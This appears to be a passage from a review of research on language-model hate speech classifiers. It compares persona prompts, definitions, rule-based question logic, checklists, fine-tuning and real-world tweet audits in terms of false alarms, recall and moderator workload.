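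Not all of the other models leaned towards "hateful". In a dataset containing only posts that annotators in five countries had unanimously called hateful, Ministral-8B missed 70% or more of the posts with many of its personas. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 missed far fewer.

The personas did not reproduce how people with the same personality types judged posts. In a survey of 293 students and staff, "feeling" types tended to label more posts as hate speech than "thinking" types, but in the models, "thinking" personas produced higher scores for "yes". Labels from a persona prompt are therefore poor evidence of what a group of people would consider hateful.

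### The number of attributes

More detail about a person does not necessarily improve predictions. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) tested every combination of eight attributes, including age, race, religion and political affiliation, on a toxicity task with a five-point scale. It measured agreement using weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses.

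| Model | Attributes in the best prompt | Kappa |
|---|---|---:|
| Mistral-7B | LGBTQ status, political affiliation | 0.323 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | LGBTQ status, race | 0.299 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Age, LGBTQ status, importance of religion | 0.294 |
| Gemma3-12B | Importance of religion | 0.271 |

DeepSeek-R1-7B did best with no attributes. The prompt with all eight attributes was not the best for any model, and for most models it caused a statistically significant loss of agreement. Where attributes helped, the gains were modest. Mistral's kappa was 0.276 without attributes, and the best of 255 combinations raised it by less than five points.

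Choosing the best combination after seeing the results favours shorter lists of attributes over the full list. There are 28 ways to choose two attributes and 56 ways to choose three, but only one way to include all eight, so the shorter lists had more chances to score well by luck. This cannot be the whole explanation, because there are 70 ways to choose four attributes and none of those combinations came first.

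An attribute's influence on human ratings poorly predicted whether it would help a model. Kamruzzaman and colleagues suggest that an attribute is more useful when its subgroups, such as liberals and conservatives, respond to the same words in similar ways. On a separate offensiveness task, only race improved agreement, and only in some models.

None of these results shows that long lists of attributes cause collapse. Kappa falls when a model rates everything a little too harshly, but also when it makes more errors in both directions. The best prompts scored well above zero, the kappa a collapsed model would get. Counting how often the model gave each rating under the prompt with all eight attributes would show whether it had become harsher, more lenient or less consistent.

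### The country a comment comes from

Platforms often know roughly where a post was written, so they can easily add the place to a prompt. In *Hate Personified*, Masud, Singh and colleagues (2024) used 1,580 English posts, each labelled by annotators in the United States, Australia, the United Kingdom, South Africa and Singapore. Before each post, they added a sentence naming one of these countries as the post's origin, then compared the model's answer with that country's labels.

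Adding a sentence that gave a post's country of origin improved FlanT5-XXL's agreement with annotators from all five countries. GPT-3.5 agreed more closely with annotators from the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia than with those from South Africa and Singapore. Masud and colleagues attributed the same post to each country in turn, so the stated origin must often have been false. The experiment therefore tests whether naming a country moves the model towards the standards of annotators there, and gives less information about whether knowing a post's true location helps.

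Better agreement with annotators doesn't show whether a model flagged more or fewer posts. If annotators in one country are stricter than those in another, naming the country in the prompt could correctly raise or lower the flag rate.

In the same study, adding a statement that a certain percentage of people had labelled the post hateful also changed the models' answers. This could help a model take account of user reports, but it would also let a coordinated group get a harmless post flagged by reporting it.

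Before testing these cues, Masud and colleagues asked several models simply whether each post was hateful. FlanT5-Small, which has only 60 million parameters, had a kappa of zero on two datasets. Its F1 scores, 0.412 and 0.391, are the same as a classifier would get by labelling every post non-hateful. A model can therefore give every post the same label even when the prompt contains no attributes or demonstrations. The two models chosen for the country tests had kappas well above zero with the same question.

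### Lists of adjectives

An earlier type of attribute prompt described toxic language with a list of adjectives. Wang and Chang (2022), in *Toxicity Detection with Generative Prompt-based Inference*, tested this on GPT-2-large, which was not trained to follow instructions. Asking whether an SBIC post showed "intentional offensiveness or toxicity" gave a macro-F1 of 0.55. Asking whether it contained "very rude, offensive, toxic, hateful, aggressive or disrespectful language" lowered the score to 0.35, and a list of three adjectives gave 0.47. Random guessing gave 0.50.

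Wang and Chang report that the longer lists made the model predict the opposite label more often. The model could have scored 0.35 either by reversing many labels or by giving nearly all posts the same one. If about 55% of the posts were offensive, as in the SBIC test by Dönmez and colleagues, a classifier that flagged everything would also have scored about 0.35.

A more specific description worked better with another method. Wang and Chang compared a post's probability after an instruction to write a toxic text with its probability after an instruction to write a non-toxic one. On HateXplain, macro-F1 was 0.43 when the instructions mentioned only "hatespeech" and 0.54 when they mentioned ethnic slurs and insults to Black people. Wang and Chang chose the more specific wording after noticing that much of the dataset's hate targeted Black people, so the wording would suit other datasets less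 well.

GPT-2's sensitivity to prompt wording is mainly of historical interest. Even with the best prompts, the model did only slightly better than guessing, and models trained to follow instructions may use a list of criteria quite differently.

### Attributes combined with demonstrations

Adding both attributes and demonstrations to a prompt could in principle combine two sources of bias. *Evaluation of Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models and Geographical Contextualization* (Hossain, Roy and Das, 2025) comes closest to reporting that models label everything "hateful" in this situation. The prompt had three demonstrations and asked the model to predict both whether a comment was hateful and which of five regions it came from, so it did not supply the region. The researchers translated 1,000 comments into English and tested three open models.

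Codellama-7B had a recall of 70.6%, a precision of 41.4% and an accuracy of 35.3%. Hossain and colleagues conclude that it was biased towards the hate speech label. But the published figures imply that it flagged all 500 non-hateful comments and only 353 of the 500 hateful ones. An accuracy of 35.3% on 1,000 comments means 353 correct labels, and the hateful comments account for all of them. The precision also implies 853 flags, 500 of them wrong.

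The scores of the other two models also imply that they misclassified every non-hateful comment. DeepSeekCoder would have had to flag all 500 non-hateful comments while missing 235 of the 500 hateful ones. A fault in the scoring is a more likely explanation for that pattern than a real preference for "hateful". The study also did not test a prompt that left out the region question or the demonstrations, so it is very weak evidence that combining them causes over-flagging. It is no evidence that the models collapse into labelling every comment hateful, since Codellama still missed 147 hateful comments.

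Zhang and colleagues' target prompt combined an attribute question with six demonstrations, and it did not lead models to give almost every text the same label. The highest flag rate in its nine results was 70%. On SBIC, it reduced Mixtral's flag rate from far too high to almost correct.

Llama-3.1's apparent shift towards "non-toxic" in the youth study by Li and colleagues is better evidence of collapse. The prompts in that study already described a young person and the features of the text before the researchers added demonstrations. To find out whether combining attributes with demonstrations causes such failures, researchers would need to test the same comments with attributes alone, demonstrations alone, both and neither, and report the flag rate for each.

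## Fixes that have been tested

A change to a prompt or a model can reduce false alarms by making the classifier stricter, which usually means missing more hate as well, or by making it better at telling hateful comments from harmless ones. Anyone who has the classifier's scores can make it stricter by raising the cut-off, so a fix that takes more work should also make it better at telling the two apart. With two labels, label-bias correction only moves the cut-off. Demonstrations chosen for their similarity to the comment seem to have improved the classifier's ability to distinguish hateful from harmless comments on HateCheck.

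A fix clearly makes the model better at telling hate speech from other text if the false positive rate falls and recall does not, or if AUC rises. When both recall and the false positive rate fall, balanced accuracy is a rough guide, though it can rise just because the fix moved a badly placed cut-off.

### Adding a definition

In the Delft University of Technology bachelor's thesis *The Alignment of Large Language Models’ Responses to Subjective Variations*, Bunovska (2026) tested six definitions of hate speech on two models with about 3 billion parameters each. Two definitions came from the criminal laws of Bulgaria and Croatia, and two from the policies of Meta and Reddit. Bunovska wrote the other two using the hate speech criteria of Khurana and colleagues.

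The definitions differ on who can be a target of hate speech. Bulgarian law covers race, nationality, ethnic origin and religion, but not gender, sexual orientation or disability. Bunovska therefore relabelled 3,634 HateCheck sentences for each definition, so "I hate women" is labelled hateful under Croatian law but not under Bulgarian law. Without relabelling, a model that correctly followed a new definition would appear to make mistakes.

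The table gives results without and then with each definition. The hateful shares and flag rates are calculated from the published scores.

| Definition (hateful share) | Model | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | Flag rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bulgarian law (28%) | Flan-T5-XL | 36% → 40% | 97% → 95% | 66% → 54% | 75% → 65% |
| Croatian law (63%) | Flan-T5-XL | 79% → 84% | 94% → 90% | 43% → 29% | 75% → 67% |
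| Meta (63%) | Flan-T5-XL | 79% → 82% | 94% → 91% | 43% → 32% | 75% → 69% |
| Reddit (50%) | Flan-T5-XL | 64% → 71% | 96% → 95% | 54% → 39% | 75% → 67% |
| Bulgarian law (28%) | Qwen2.5-3B | 32% → 33% | 100% → 100% | 82% → 77% | 87% → 83% |
| Croatian law (63%) | Qwen2.5-3B | 72% → 75% | 99% → 98% | 66% → 56% | 87% → 82% |
| Meta (63%) | Qwen2.5-3B | 72% → 70% | 99% → 100% | 66% → 70% | 87% → 88% |
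| Reddit (50%) | Qwen2.5-3B | 57% → 59% | 100% → 100% | 74% → 68% | 87% → 84% |

Most of the definitions lowered the false positive rate with little loss of recall, but they barely brought the models' flag rates closer to the correct rate. More than twice as many sentences are hateful under Croatian law as under Bulgarian law, yet Flan-T5 flagged 67% of sentences with one country's definition and 65% with the other's.

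Nearly all the labels that changed were flags that Flan-T5 withdrew. With the Bulgarian definition, 91% of the changes were corrections, compared with about 64% if it had withdrawn flags at random. With the Croatian definition, 69% were corrections, compared with 21% at random. The definitions therefore made Flan-T5 flag less text and also made it slightly better at distinguishing hate speech from other text.

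Meta's policy had the opposite effect on Qwen2.5, where only 38% of the changed labels were corrections. Bunovska suggests that the policy's length may have contributed. Some errors also persisted with almost any definition. Flan-T5 flagged "I never said that women are scum" when given five of the six definitions, though the sentence isn't hateful under any of them. The thesis used one set of short test sentences and no significance tests, so small differences between definitions mean little.

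Melis and colleagues built their definitions from interchangeable parts, which makes the effect of each part easier to see. They kept the original labels and tested three models on 3,901 texts from each of three datasets. On HateCheck, Llama-3-8B reached a macro-F1 of 84.8 without a definition and at most 80.2 with one. Mistral-7B improved from 78.6 to 81.7 with its best definition, and Flan-T5-XL improved from 72.2 to 76.3. These gains are probably somewhat inflated because each comes from the best of many definitions.

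Length had no consistent effect either. Among the first group of definitions, longer definitions correlated with lower HateCheck scores for Mistral (−0.96) and higher scores for Flan-T5 (0.62). Adding a definition made Llama-3 flag more harmless texts and miss fewer hateful ones, but it made Mistral flag fewer harmless texts.

One definition given to Mistral reduced one type of error but increased another, while a second definition reduced both. The first stated that attacks on someone's personality, ideas or opinions are not hate speech. Compared with no definition, it cut Mistral's errors on misleading non-hateful sentences from 35% to 23%, but raised its errors on hateful sentences with disguised spelling from 21% to 29%. The second stated that hate can be implicit, and it lowered the two error rates to 28% and 20%. Describing what to flag may therefore be more useful than describing what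 not to flag, though this evidence comes from a single model on a single test set.

Paschalides and colleagues ran the broadest test, comparing seven models on four datasets with and without each dataset's own definition. Adding the definition significantly improved results in eight of the 28 comparisons and significantly worsened them in another eight, while twelve were inconclusive. The overall score could change little even when many labels changed. On the Dynamic dataset, the definition changed Qwen3.5-4B's answer for 21% of texts, correcting it for 7% and making it wrong for 14%. Even CoPE, a model trained to apply written policies, scored about two points lower on every dataset with the definition.

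The largest gains were on HateXplain, where macro-F1 rose by 20 points for Qwen3.5-2B and 10 for Qwen3.5-4B. The HateXplain prompt also told the models to count merely offensive posts as non-hateful, which addresses one of the most common causes of false alarms. Paschalides and colleagues did not test that instruction separately from the definition.

### The wording and layout of a policy

*Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the form of a prompt matters when the rules in it stay the same. Moderators had labelled 2,115 playlist requests from a music platform, and GPT-4o-mini had to assign requests to one of six categories: hate, harm, self-harm, sexual content, attempts to bypass the model's restrictions, or no violation.

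The researchers rewrote the policy in several ways while trying to keep its meaning. A version with headings and bullet points was the most accurate, and a wordy version was the least accurate. Switching between plain text and data formats such as XML and JSON also changed accuracy.

Two versions of the policy, one with altered punctuation and one with tighter phrasing, had almost identical accuracy over five runs (78.9% and 79.0%) but produced different answers for some of the same requests. A platform could therefore make small edits to its policy, see no change in overall accuracy and still start treating some users' posts differently.

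When Palla and colleagues added facts and examples to the policy in stages, average accuracy rose, although accuracy in individual categories went up and down. These additions gave the model new information, whereas the wordy version had used more words for the same rules. The study reports only accuracy, so it is unclear whether any version reduced false alarms without missing more violations. Hate was only one of the six categories, and playlist requests are very different from arguments on social media.

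### Questions joined by fixed logic

A model can read a full legal definition and still give a verdict that contradicts it. In Rulemapping, the method that von Cossel tested on German posts, the model never gives a verdict. It answers yes or no to questions about single elements of an offence, and fixed logic combines the answers. Section 130(1) of the German Criminal Code, on incitement to hatred, becomes roughly this:

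punishable = attack AND suited to disturbing the public peace AND protected target

attack = incitement to hatred OR call for violent or arbitrary measures

protected target = national, racial, religious or ethnic group OR section of the population OR individual attacked for belonging to one of these

Von Cossel analyzes a post that insults ethnic Germans as "potatoes" and calls for them to be wiped out. The post calls for violence, and Germans are a protected national group. But as von Cossel reads the law, an attack on the majority population is not suited to disturbing the public peace in the required sense. The provision requires all three elements, so the post is not punishable under it.

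The version in the experiment had somewhat more detailed questions, each with a short summary of the relevant court decisions and legal commentary. A legal researcher with no special knowledge of section 130 spent about three hours building this version, then another four to five refining it on about 50 other cases.

Two paid lay annotators had assessed 1,000 posts against 15 legal elements, and the main test used the 868 posts on which they agreed. Von Cossel compared Rulemapping with two ordinary prompts. The direct prompt contained the name of the provision and an instruction to answer "y" or "n". The long prompt contained the statute, definitions of its elements, the logic connecting them, and an instruction to work through the elements in order before giving a verdict. Each table cell gives precision, then recall.

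| Model | Direct prompt | Long legal prompt | Rulemapping |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral Large | 35%, 89% | 49%, 69% | 86%, 89% |
| GPT-4o | 37%, 91% | 34%, 99% | 83%, 84% |
| GPT-o1 | 34%, 100% | 36%, 100% | 80%, 82% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28%, 100% | 37%, 93% | 48%, 91% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 34%, 95% | 37%, 94% | 75%, 50% |
| GPT-5 mini | 33%, 97% | 29%, 100% | 73%, 14% |

The long prompt did not reliably improve results. It lowered precision for GPT-4o and GPT-5 mini, and for Mistral Large it raised precision by 14 points but lowered recall by 20. Rulemapping raised precision for every model. The best three reached precision of 80% to 86% while keeping recall at 82% to 89%.

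As with DeepSeek V3, GPT-o1's low precision with the direct prompt did not mean that it flagged nearly everything. Its accuracy was 82%, so the formula for recovering prevalence gives

*p* = 0.18 / (1 − 2 + 1/0.34) = 0.18/1.94 ≈ 9%

flag rate = 0.093/0.34 ≈ 27%

GPT-o1 therefore flagged about three times as many posts as were punishable, but only about 20% of the harmless ones.

All the published recall figures fit a total of 80 punishable posts, so the number of errors can be estimated. Mistral Large caught 71 of the 80 with both the direct prompt and Rulemapping, but Rulemapping cut its false alarms from about 130 to about 12. Since recall did not fall, Rulemapping made the model better at distinguishing punishable posts from others, rather than just raising the threshold for flagging. With Rulemapping, GPT-4o caught six fewer punishable posts and raised about 110 fewer false alarms than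 with the direct prompt.

Results for the other models were more mixed. DeepSeek V3's balanced accuracy rose from about 87% to 91%, but GPT-o1's stayed at about 90%, so GPT-o1 may have gained precision mostly by losing recall. Balanced accuracy fell from 88% to 74% for GPT-OSS-120B and from 89% to 57% for GPT-5 mini, which caught only 11 of the 80 punishable posts.

Joining questions with AND makes such losses likely because a single wrong "no" is enough to miss a punishable post, a weakness Von Cossel acknowledges. If a model correctly answers "yes" to each of three required questions 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will catch only about 73% of punishable posts (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

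Von Cossel attributes the over-flagging to "scope drift", in which a model treats an offensive post as illegal. For instance, most of the ordinary prompts led models to flag posts about Holocaust denial, which a different subsection of the law covers. This is consistent with other evidence that models treat offensive speech as hate. Asking models separately about the target and the public peace would help to correct this.

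The result warrants caution because Von Cossel is affiliated with the Rulemapping Group in Berlin as well as a Max Planck Institute, and the experiment used a proprietary commercial version of the method. Removing the 132 posts on which the annotators disagreed also made the main test easier. The classification outputs are public, so others can check the scores.

Rulemapping also raised far fewer false alarms than the long prompt on a separate set of 102 posts labelled by one legal expert. With GPT-4o, it cut false alarms from 22 to five but missed one of the nine punishable posts, all of which the long prompt caught. Rulemapping's precision was lower than in the main test, at 62% for GPT-4o and 53% for Mistral Large. With only nine punishable posts, each miss lowers recall by 11 percentage points, so this set cannot establish which model is best.

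### Component questions compared with a moved cut-off

Paschalides and colleagues tested a similar idea on six structured decision-model set-ups, two commercial language models and two other classifiers. A structured decision model takes a text, a question and a list of permitted answers, and returns one answer with a score for each option. Some are small models built for this purpose, while others use the answer probabilities of an ordinary language model.

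For most datasets, the researchers replaced the direct question with two, asking whether the text targets people for a relevant characteristic and whether it is abusive. A comment counted as hateful only if both answers were "yes". The direct prompt contained the same definition and rule, so the two prompts differed mainly in what the model had to decide.

Replacing the direct question with component questions significantly improved macro-F1 in six of 30 comparisons on Dynamic, Measuring Hate Speech and HateXplain, and lowered it in 11. On HateCheck it produced no significant gains and three losses. The biggest improvement was for Qwen3.5-2B on Measuring Hate Speech, where the direct question had led to label collapse. The component questions removed 1,255 false positives and raised macro-F1 from 0.220 to 0.578. In 96% of those cases, the model labeled the comment as abusive but not targeting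 anyone's identity, a distinction between offensive and hateful speech that its direct answer had missed.

The same rule could also suppress correct flags. The recall of Decider, a small decision model, on HateCheck was 76% with the direct question and 17% with the component questions. On the three main datasets, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol instead had higher recall and lower precision with the component questions, and neither improved significantly on any of them.

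To test whether a different cut-off could do as well as the component questions, the researchers scored 200 labelled texts from each dataset with the direct question. They chose the cut-off with the best macro-F1 on those texts, then applied it to the test set. The table compares the three approaches by macro-F1.

| Model and dataset | Direct question | Component questions | Direct question, tuned cut-off |
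|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Laya, Dynamic | 0.655 | 0.534 | 0.650 |
| Laya, Measuring Hate Speech | 0.695 | 0.732 | 0.696 |
| Laya, HateXplain | 0.733 | 0.775 | 0.795 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Dynamic | 0.674 | 0.655 | 0.718 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Measuring Hate Speech | 0.719 | 0.681 | 0.709 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, HateXplain | 0.688 | 0.695 | 0.737 |
| Jev, Dynamic | 0.821 | 0.845 | 0.845 |
| Jev, Measuring Hate Speech | 0.668 | 0.661 | 0.678 |
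| Jev, HateXplain | 0.738 | 0.728 | 0.756 |

For these models, labelling 200 comments and moving the cut-off was usually a better fix than asking component questions. The questions were significantly better than the tuned cut-off in only one case, Laya on Measuring Hate Speech, and significantly worse in three. They also improved Laya's results on HateXplain, but the tuned cut-off did at least as well.

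Von Cossel's results cannot be tested the same way because those models returned labels without scores. Still, a stricter threshold alone does not easily explain why Mistral Large's recall was unchanged. Several differences between the studies could account for Von Cossel's better results. In Rulemapping, the models answered each question separately, with legal material supplied for each one, whereas Luna and Sol answered all the questions in a single reply. German law also requires that a post be suited to disturbing the public peace, which gives the logic one more way to exclude a post that is merely offensive. Removing these features one at a time would show which matter.

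The decision model Jev, which runs as an online service, scored 0.960 on HateCheck with the direct question, while GPT-6 Sol scored 0.976. Jev cost about 3% as much. Decider beat both commercial models by 11 to 12 points on Measuring Hate Speech but was far behind them on Dynamic and HateCheck. As with other fixes, users have to test a replacement model on their own data, because a model's rank on one dataset was a poor guide to its rank on another.

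A small decision model can also label the comments it is confident about and pass the rest to a larger model. Paschalides and colleagues tried this with Laya, sending GPT-6 Sol the 20% of comments Laya was least confident about. Macro-F1 rose from 0.658 to 0.729 on Dynamic, from 0.696 to 0.721 on Measuring Hate Speech and from 0.730 to 0.763 on HateXplain. Sending the same comments to GPT-5.6 Luna, which over-flags much more than Sol, lowered the HateXplain score to 0.714.

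### A checklist with a trained decision tree

Fixed logic can be too strict when annotators did not apply the rules exactly as written. *xList-Hate* instead learns from labelled data how to combine a language model's answers to ten separate questions about a comment, such as whether it uses a slur, dehumanises a group, threatens harm, or quotes hate without endorsing it. Each prompt includes a reason for the question and a few examples, and no prompt asks whether the comment is hate speech.

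The answers go to a decision tree, a short chain of yes-or-no branches. Each path ends in a group of training comments, and the share of hateful ones in that group becomes the score. A user can read the path to see which answers led to the label.

The paper reports AUC, which directly measures how well a model separates hateful from non-hateful text. The table covers Mistral-7B and for comparison BERT, an older and much smaller model that researchers often fine-tune for this task. Every trained version used HateXplain as its training data, so the other four columns show performance on datasets not used in training.

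| Classifier | HateXplain | Measuring Hate Speech | Stormfront | ETHOS | HateCheck |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral-7B, direct question | 62% | 70% | 80% | 85% | 84% |
| Mistral-7B, checklist and tree | 83% | 82% | 88% | 91% | 93% |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 93% | 79% | 86% | 88% | 92% |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 87% | 67% | 78% | 71% | 60% |

The checklist beat the direct question on all five datasets. With trees trained on other datasets, it did better in 37 of 40 comparisons across the study's eight language models. Two of the three exceptions involved the smallest model, which has 1 billion parameters. This is the most consistent evidence that asking several questions can help models distinguish hate speech from other text.

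The comparison does not isolate the effect of the questions, because the checklist also had examples in its prompts, ten answers instead of one, and a tree trained on thousands of labelled comments. A fairer baseline would be a direct prompt with similar examples, run ten times, with its answers combined in the same way. Without precision and recall, readers cannot tell how many false alarms the checklist would remove at a given cut-off.

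The tree did not follow the textbook definition closely. The questions about dehumanisation, threats and slurs had the most influence, while the question about whether the comment targets a protected group had very little. The paper suggests that the more severe features already imply a target. If so, asking about the target adds little on hate speech datasets, but it could matter more on a feed full of personal insults.

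The paper also argues that the checklist is robust to errors in the reference labels, and gives five examples where the tree disagrees with them. One is a song lyric that the annotators labelled hateful but the tree did not, because the model classified the speaker as quoting. That classification is plausible, but the tree's score for its chosen label was 60% or less in all five examples, so they provide little evidence about whether the tree or the annotators were right.

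Ten questions also take longer to answer. On the researchers' graphics card, the full checklist took about 0.6 seconds per comment with Mistral-7B and 2.7 seconds with the largest model, Gemma-3-27B. That is practical for a research dataset or a second check on flagged posts, but running it on every post on a large platform would take a lot of computing time.

### Training on labelled comments

Fine-tuning gave the largest improvement when the test data came from the same dataset as the training data. Mistral-7B's AUC on HateXplain rose from 62% with a direct question to 93% after fine-tuning on that dataset. No prompt change in the same study raised AUC nearly as much.

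Even simple trained classifiers could beat a leading commercial model at separating hateful posts from offensive ones. Paschalides and colleagues trained a logistic regression on word and character patterns from 5,000 HateXplain posts. Its macro-F1 with three labels was 0.639, compared with 0.604 for GPT-6 Sol, which labelled 42% of offensive posts as hate. The trained classifier had learned how the HateXplain annotators told the two apart, which is difficult to convey in a definition.

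That advantage often disappeared on other datasets. DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, had a macro-F1 of about 0.80 to 0.82 on the dataset it was trained on. After training on Measuring Hate Speech, it scored only 0.273 on HateCheck. Flagging nothing would have scored 0.238, so the model probably missed nearly all of the hate. A platform that replaced an over-flagging prompted model with such a classifier could end up flagging too little.

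The training data made a large difference. DistilBERT scored 0.845 on HateCheck after training on Dynamic, probably because both datasets contain texts written to test classifiers. *xList-Hate* compared BERT trained on HateXplain with Mistral-7B given a direct question and no training. BERT did clearly better on HateXplain but worse on all four datasets it wasn't trained on.

Fine-tuned language models usually transferred to other datasets better than BERT did. After training on Measuring Hate Speech, Mistral-7B averaged 89% AUC on the other four datasets, almost the same as on Measuring Hate Speech itself. But after training on HateXplain, Mistral-24B had an AUC of 92% on that dataset and only 52% on HateCheck, which is close to chance.

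*xList-Hate* reports that its checklist is more robust than fine-tuning, measuring robustness as AUC on unfamiliar data divided by AUC on familiar data. A method can score well on this ratio just because its AUC on familiar data is low. But the fine-tuned model had the higher average AUC on unfamiliar datasets in 16 of 24 comparisons. The checklist did better mainly with the larger models, and only when the training data came from HateXplain or Stormfront, a white supremacist forum.

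## Results on representative samples and on platforms

Most test sets contain far more hate than a real feed, but two research groups have run language models on large collections not selected for hate, one of tweets and one of news comments. Platforms publish much less.

### One day of tweets

In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation on Twitter*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) used a record of every public tweet posted in 24 hours in September 2022, each collected about ten minutes after posting. They excluded retweets and sampled tweets for eight languages and for four countries where most tweets are in English. For each of these twelve groups, they drew 30,000 tweets at random and 15,000 in proportion to their early likes, replies and shares, for a total of 540,000.

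Three native speakers labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral under Twitter's policy at the time, and the majority decided the label. The researchers hid four known violations in every batch of 2,500 tweets and returned the batch if an annotator missed one. The first author then checked every tweet that at least one annotator had called hateful. Agreement was still only moderate, with an average Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several raters beyond chance, of 0.47 across the languages.

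The average prevalence of hate speech in the random samples was 0.29% (0.42% in an earlier version of the paper), compared with 0.7% in HateDay, which also counts attacks on political groups. At this rate, even 30,000 tweets contain few positive cases. The Portuguese sample has 32 and the French sample has 181, the most of any language, so results for a single language are imprecise.

### GPT-5.1 on unselected tweets

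The researchers gave GPT-5.1 a zero-shot prompt and one tweet at a time. The prompt defined hate speech, listed five common forms of it, and included an instruction to answer 0 if a post was merely offensive, political or profane. GPT-5.1 still reached high recall only with very low precision. The paper plots one point per language and gives no table of values, so the exact precision in each language is unclear.

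GPT-5.1 may still have flagged only a small share of tweets. If its recall was 80% and its precision 10%, it would have flagged 2.3% of tweets, eight times the prevalence. At that rate, it would wrongly flag roughly two million tweets a day across the eight languages.

The result also comes from a single prompt, in which Tonneau and colleagues told GPT-5.1 to count "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group. This broad wording may have led the model to flag borderline tweets. They did not try a stricter definition, few-shot examples or separate questions about each element of hate speech.

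Better prompts would probably help, but the rarity of hate speech limits how much. Mistral Large with Rulemapping was among the most precise prompted classifiers on German posts, wrongly flagging about 12 of 788 harmless posts. If it kept the same error rates on a feed where 0.29% of posts were hate speech, only about one in seven of its flags would be correct.

### Average precision

For the trained classifiers in the audit, which produce scores, the researchers reported average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve. It is the mean of the precision at each hateful tweet's position when the tweets are sorted from the highest score to the lowest. If three hateful tweets are in positions 1, 4 and 10, the precision at those positions is 1/1, 2/4 and 3/10, so average precision is 0.60. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random order scores roughly the prevalence of hateful tweets.

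The identity-attack score from Google's Perspective API had the highest average precision in all eight languages. The table shows its average precision in each language, the prevalence of hate speech in each random sample, and the ratio of the two.

| Language | Hateful tweets in 30,000 | Prevalence | Average precision | Multiple of a random order |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Arabic | 76 | 0.25% | 0.08 | about 30 |
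| English | 58 | 0.19% | 0.11 | about 60 |
| French | 181 | 0.60% | 0.31 | about 50 |
| German | 74 | 0.25% | 0.12 | about 50 |
| Indonesian | 37 | 0.12% | 0.08 | about 65 |
| Portuguese | 32 | 0.11% | 0.21 | about 200 |
| Spanish | 97 | 0.32% | 0.28 | about 85 |
| Turkish | 151 | 0.50% | 0.02 | about 4 |

None of these scores is good enough for automatic removal. The researchers found no cut-off with both high precision and high recall in any language. But in every language except Turkish, which Perspective does not support, the ranking was at least 30 times better than a random order by this measure.

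Small prompted models ranked tweets less well than trained classifiers on the HateDay samples. Tonneau and colleagues tested two prompted models of 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 and the multilingual Aya 23. Averaged over the eight languages, average precision was 4.2% for each prompted model, 8.8% for the best open-source classifier in each language and 17.9% for Perspective. The study tried only one prompt, and both models date from 2024, so the gap may be smaller with other prompts or newer models.

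Perspective stopped accepting new users in February 2026 and will close at the end of the year, according to Yue and Vance, who expect researchers to replace it with language models.

The HateDay study also tested how well results on standard test sets carry over to real tweets. Average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on existing research datasets and 9.4% on the representative tweets. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that standard tests greatly overestimate real-world performance. This is right for precision, the figure that matters to anyone who acts on flags. But the drop is a misleading measure of how well the models rank comments. About 69% of the English HateCheck sentences are hateful, so ranking them at random would score about 69%, compared with 0.7% on the tweets. Much of the drop comes from the rarity of hate in the tweets, and it is impossible to tell from average precision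 alone how much comes from harder comments.

### Offensive tweets among the highest scores

In the audit, offensive tweets made up an average of 38% of the top-scoring 0.5% of tweets across languages, and often outnumbered hateful ones. The top 0.5% of each sample contained 150 tweets, but six of the eight languages had fewer than 100 hateful tweets in total, so in those languages even a perfect classifier would have included many non-hateful tweets. However, half the hateful tweets ranked below the top 0.5%, which would not have happened with a perfect classifier.

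Offensive tweets outnumber hateful ones, which adds to the confusion between the two. In the HateDay samples, offensive tweets were 2.5 times as common as hateful ones in French and 19 times as common in Portuguese. Where the ratio was higher, offensive tweets made up a larger share of the top-ranked tweets. A test set with equal numbers of hateful and offensive comments would understate this problem.

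When Tonneau and colleagues read the neutral tweets with high scores, they found many that quoted hate speech, such as a question about who had called Ukrainians "subhumans". Some would have been hateful with a few letters changed. Others were replies that might have been hateful, depending on the tweet they answered. These error analyses cover only the best-scoring trained classifiers. GPT-5.1's false alarms may have had different causes, and its prompt had specifically excluded offensive posts.

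The HateDay study also found that in ten of the twelve samples, attacks on political groups were overrepresented among the hateful tweets that classifiers missed. Attacks based on gender were overrepresented in seven. Models did better where the targets in existing research datasets resembled the targets on Twitter (a correlation of 0.76), while the amount of labelled data did not correlate significantly with performance. This suggests that the choice of training examples matters more than their number, but the comparison covers only about a dozen languages and countries.

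### Ranking tweets for human review

The scores are more useful for choosing which tweets people should read. In the audit, about half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. If 0.29% of tweets are hateful, about one in 22 tweets in that slice (4.5%) is hateful. That is far too few for automatic removal, but a reviewer who reads the slice finds hate about 16 times as often as one who reads tweets at random.

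Catching more than half of the hateful tweets requires reviewing many more tweets. In the HateDay samples, reviewing the top 1% of tweets caught only 20% to 40% of the hateful ones in most languages and countries. Reviewing the top 10% caught 70% to 90% in most of them, but only 40% in Turkish. For English alone, that 10% was 5.1 million tweets a day.

Tonneau and colleagues then simulated how many moderators such a system would need. The share of tweets that moderators can review is

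share reviewed = *M* × *r* × *h* / (*k* × *V*)

where *M* is the number of moderators, *r* the tweets each reads per hour, *h* the hours worked per day, *k* the number of people who read each tweet and *V* the number of tweets per day. The main simulation assumes 100 tweets an hour, eight hours a day and three readers per tweet. Each moderator then accounts for about 267 finished tweets a day, and reviewing 1% of English tweets would take about 1,900 moderators.

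The simulated moderators read tweets in order of hate score multiplied by the logarithm of one plus the tweet's engagement in its first ten minutes, so tweets that nobody had liked, shared or answered came last. Two thirds of the hateful tweets had no early engagement, while the most popular 11% received 80% of the early engagement. Moderators could therefore prevent much of the exposure to hate without finding most of the hateful tweets.

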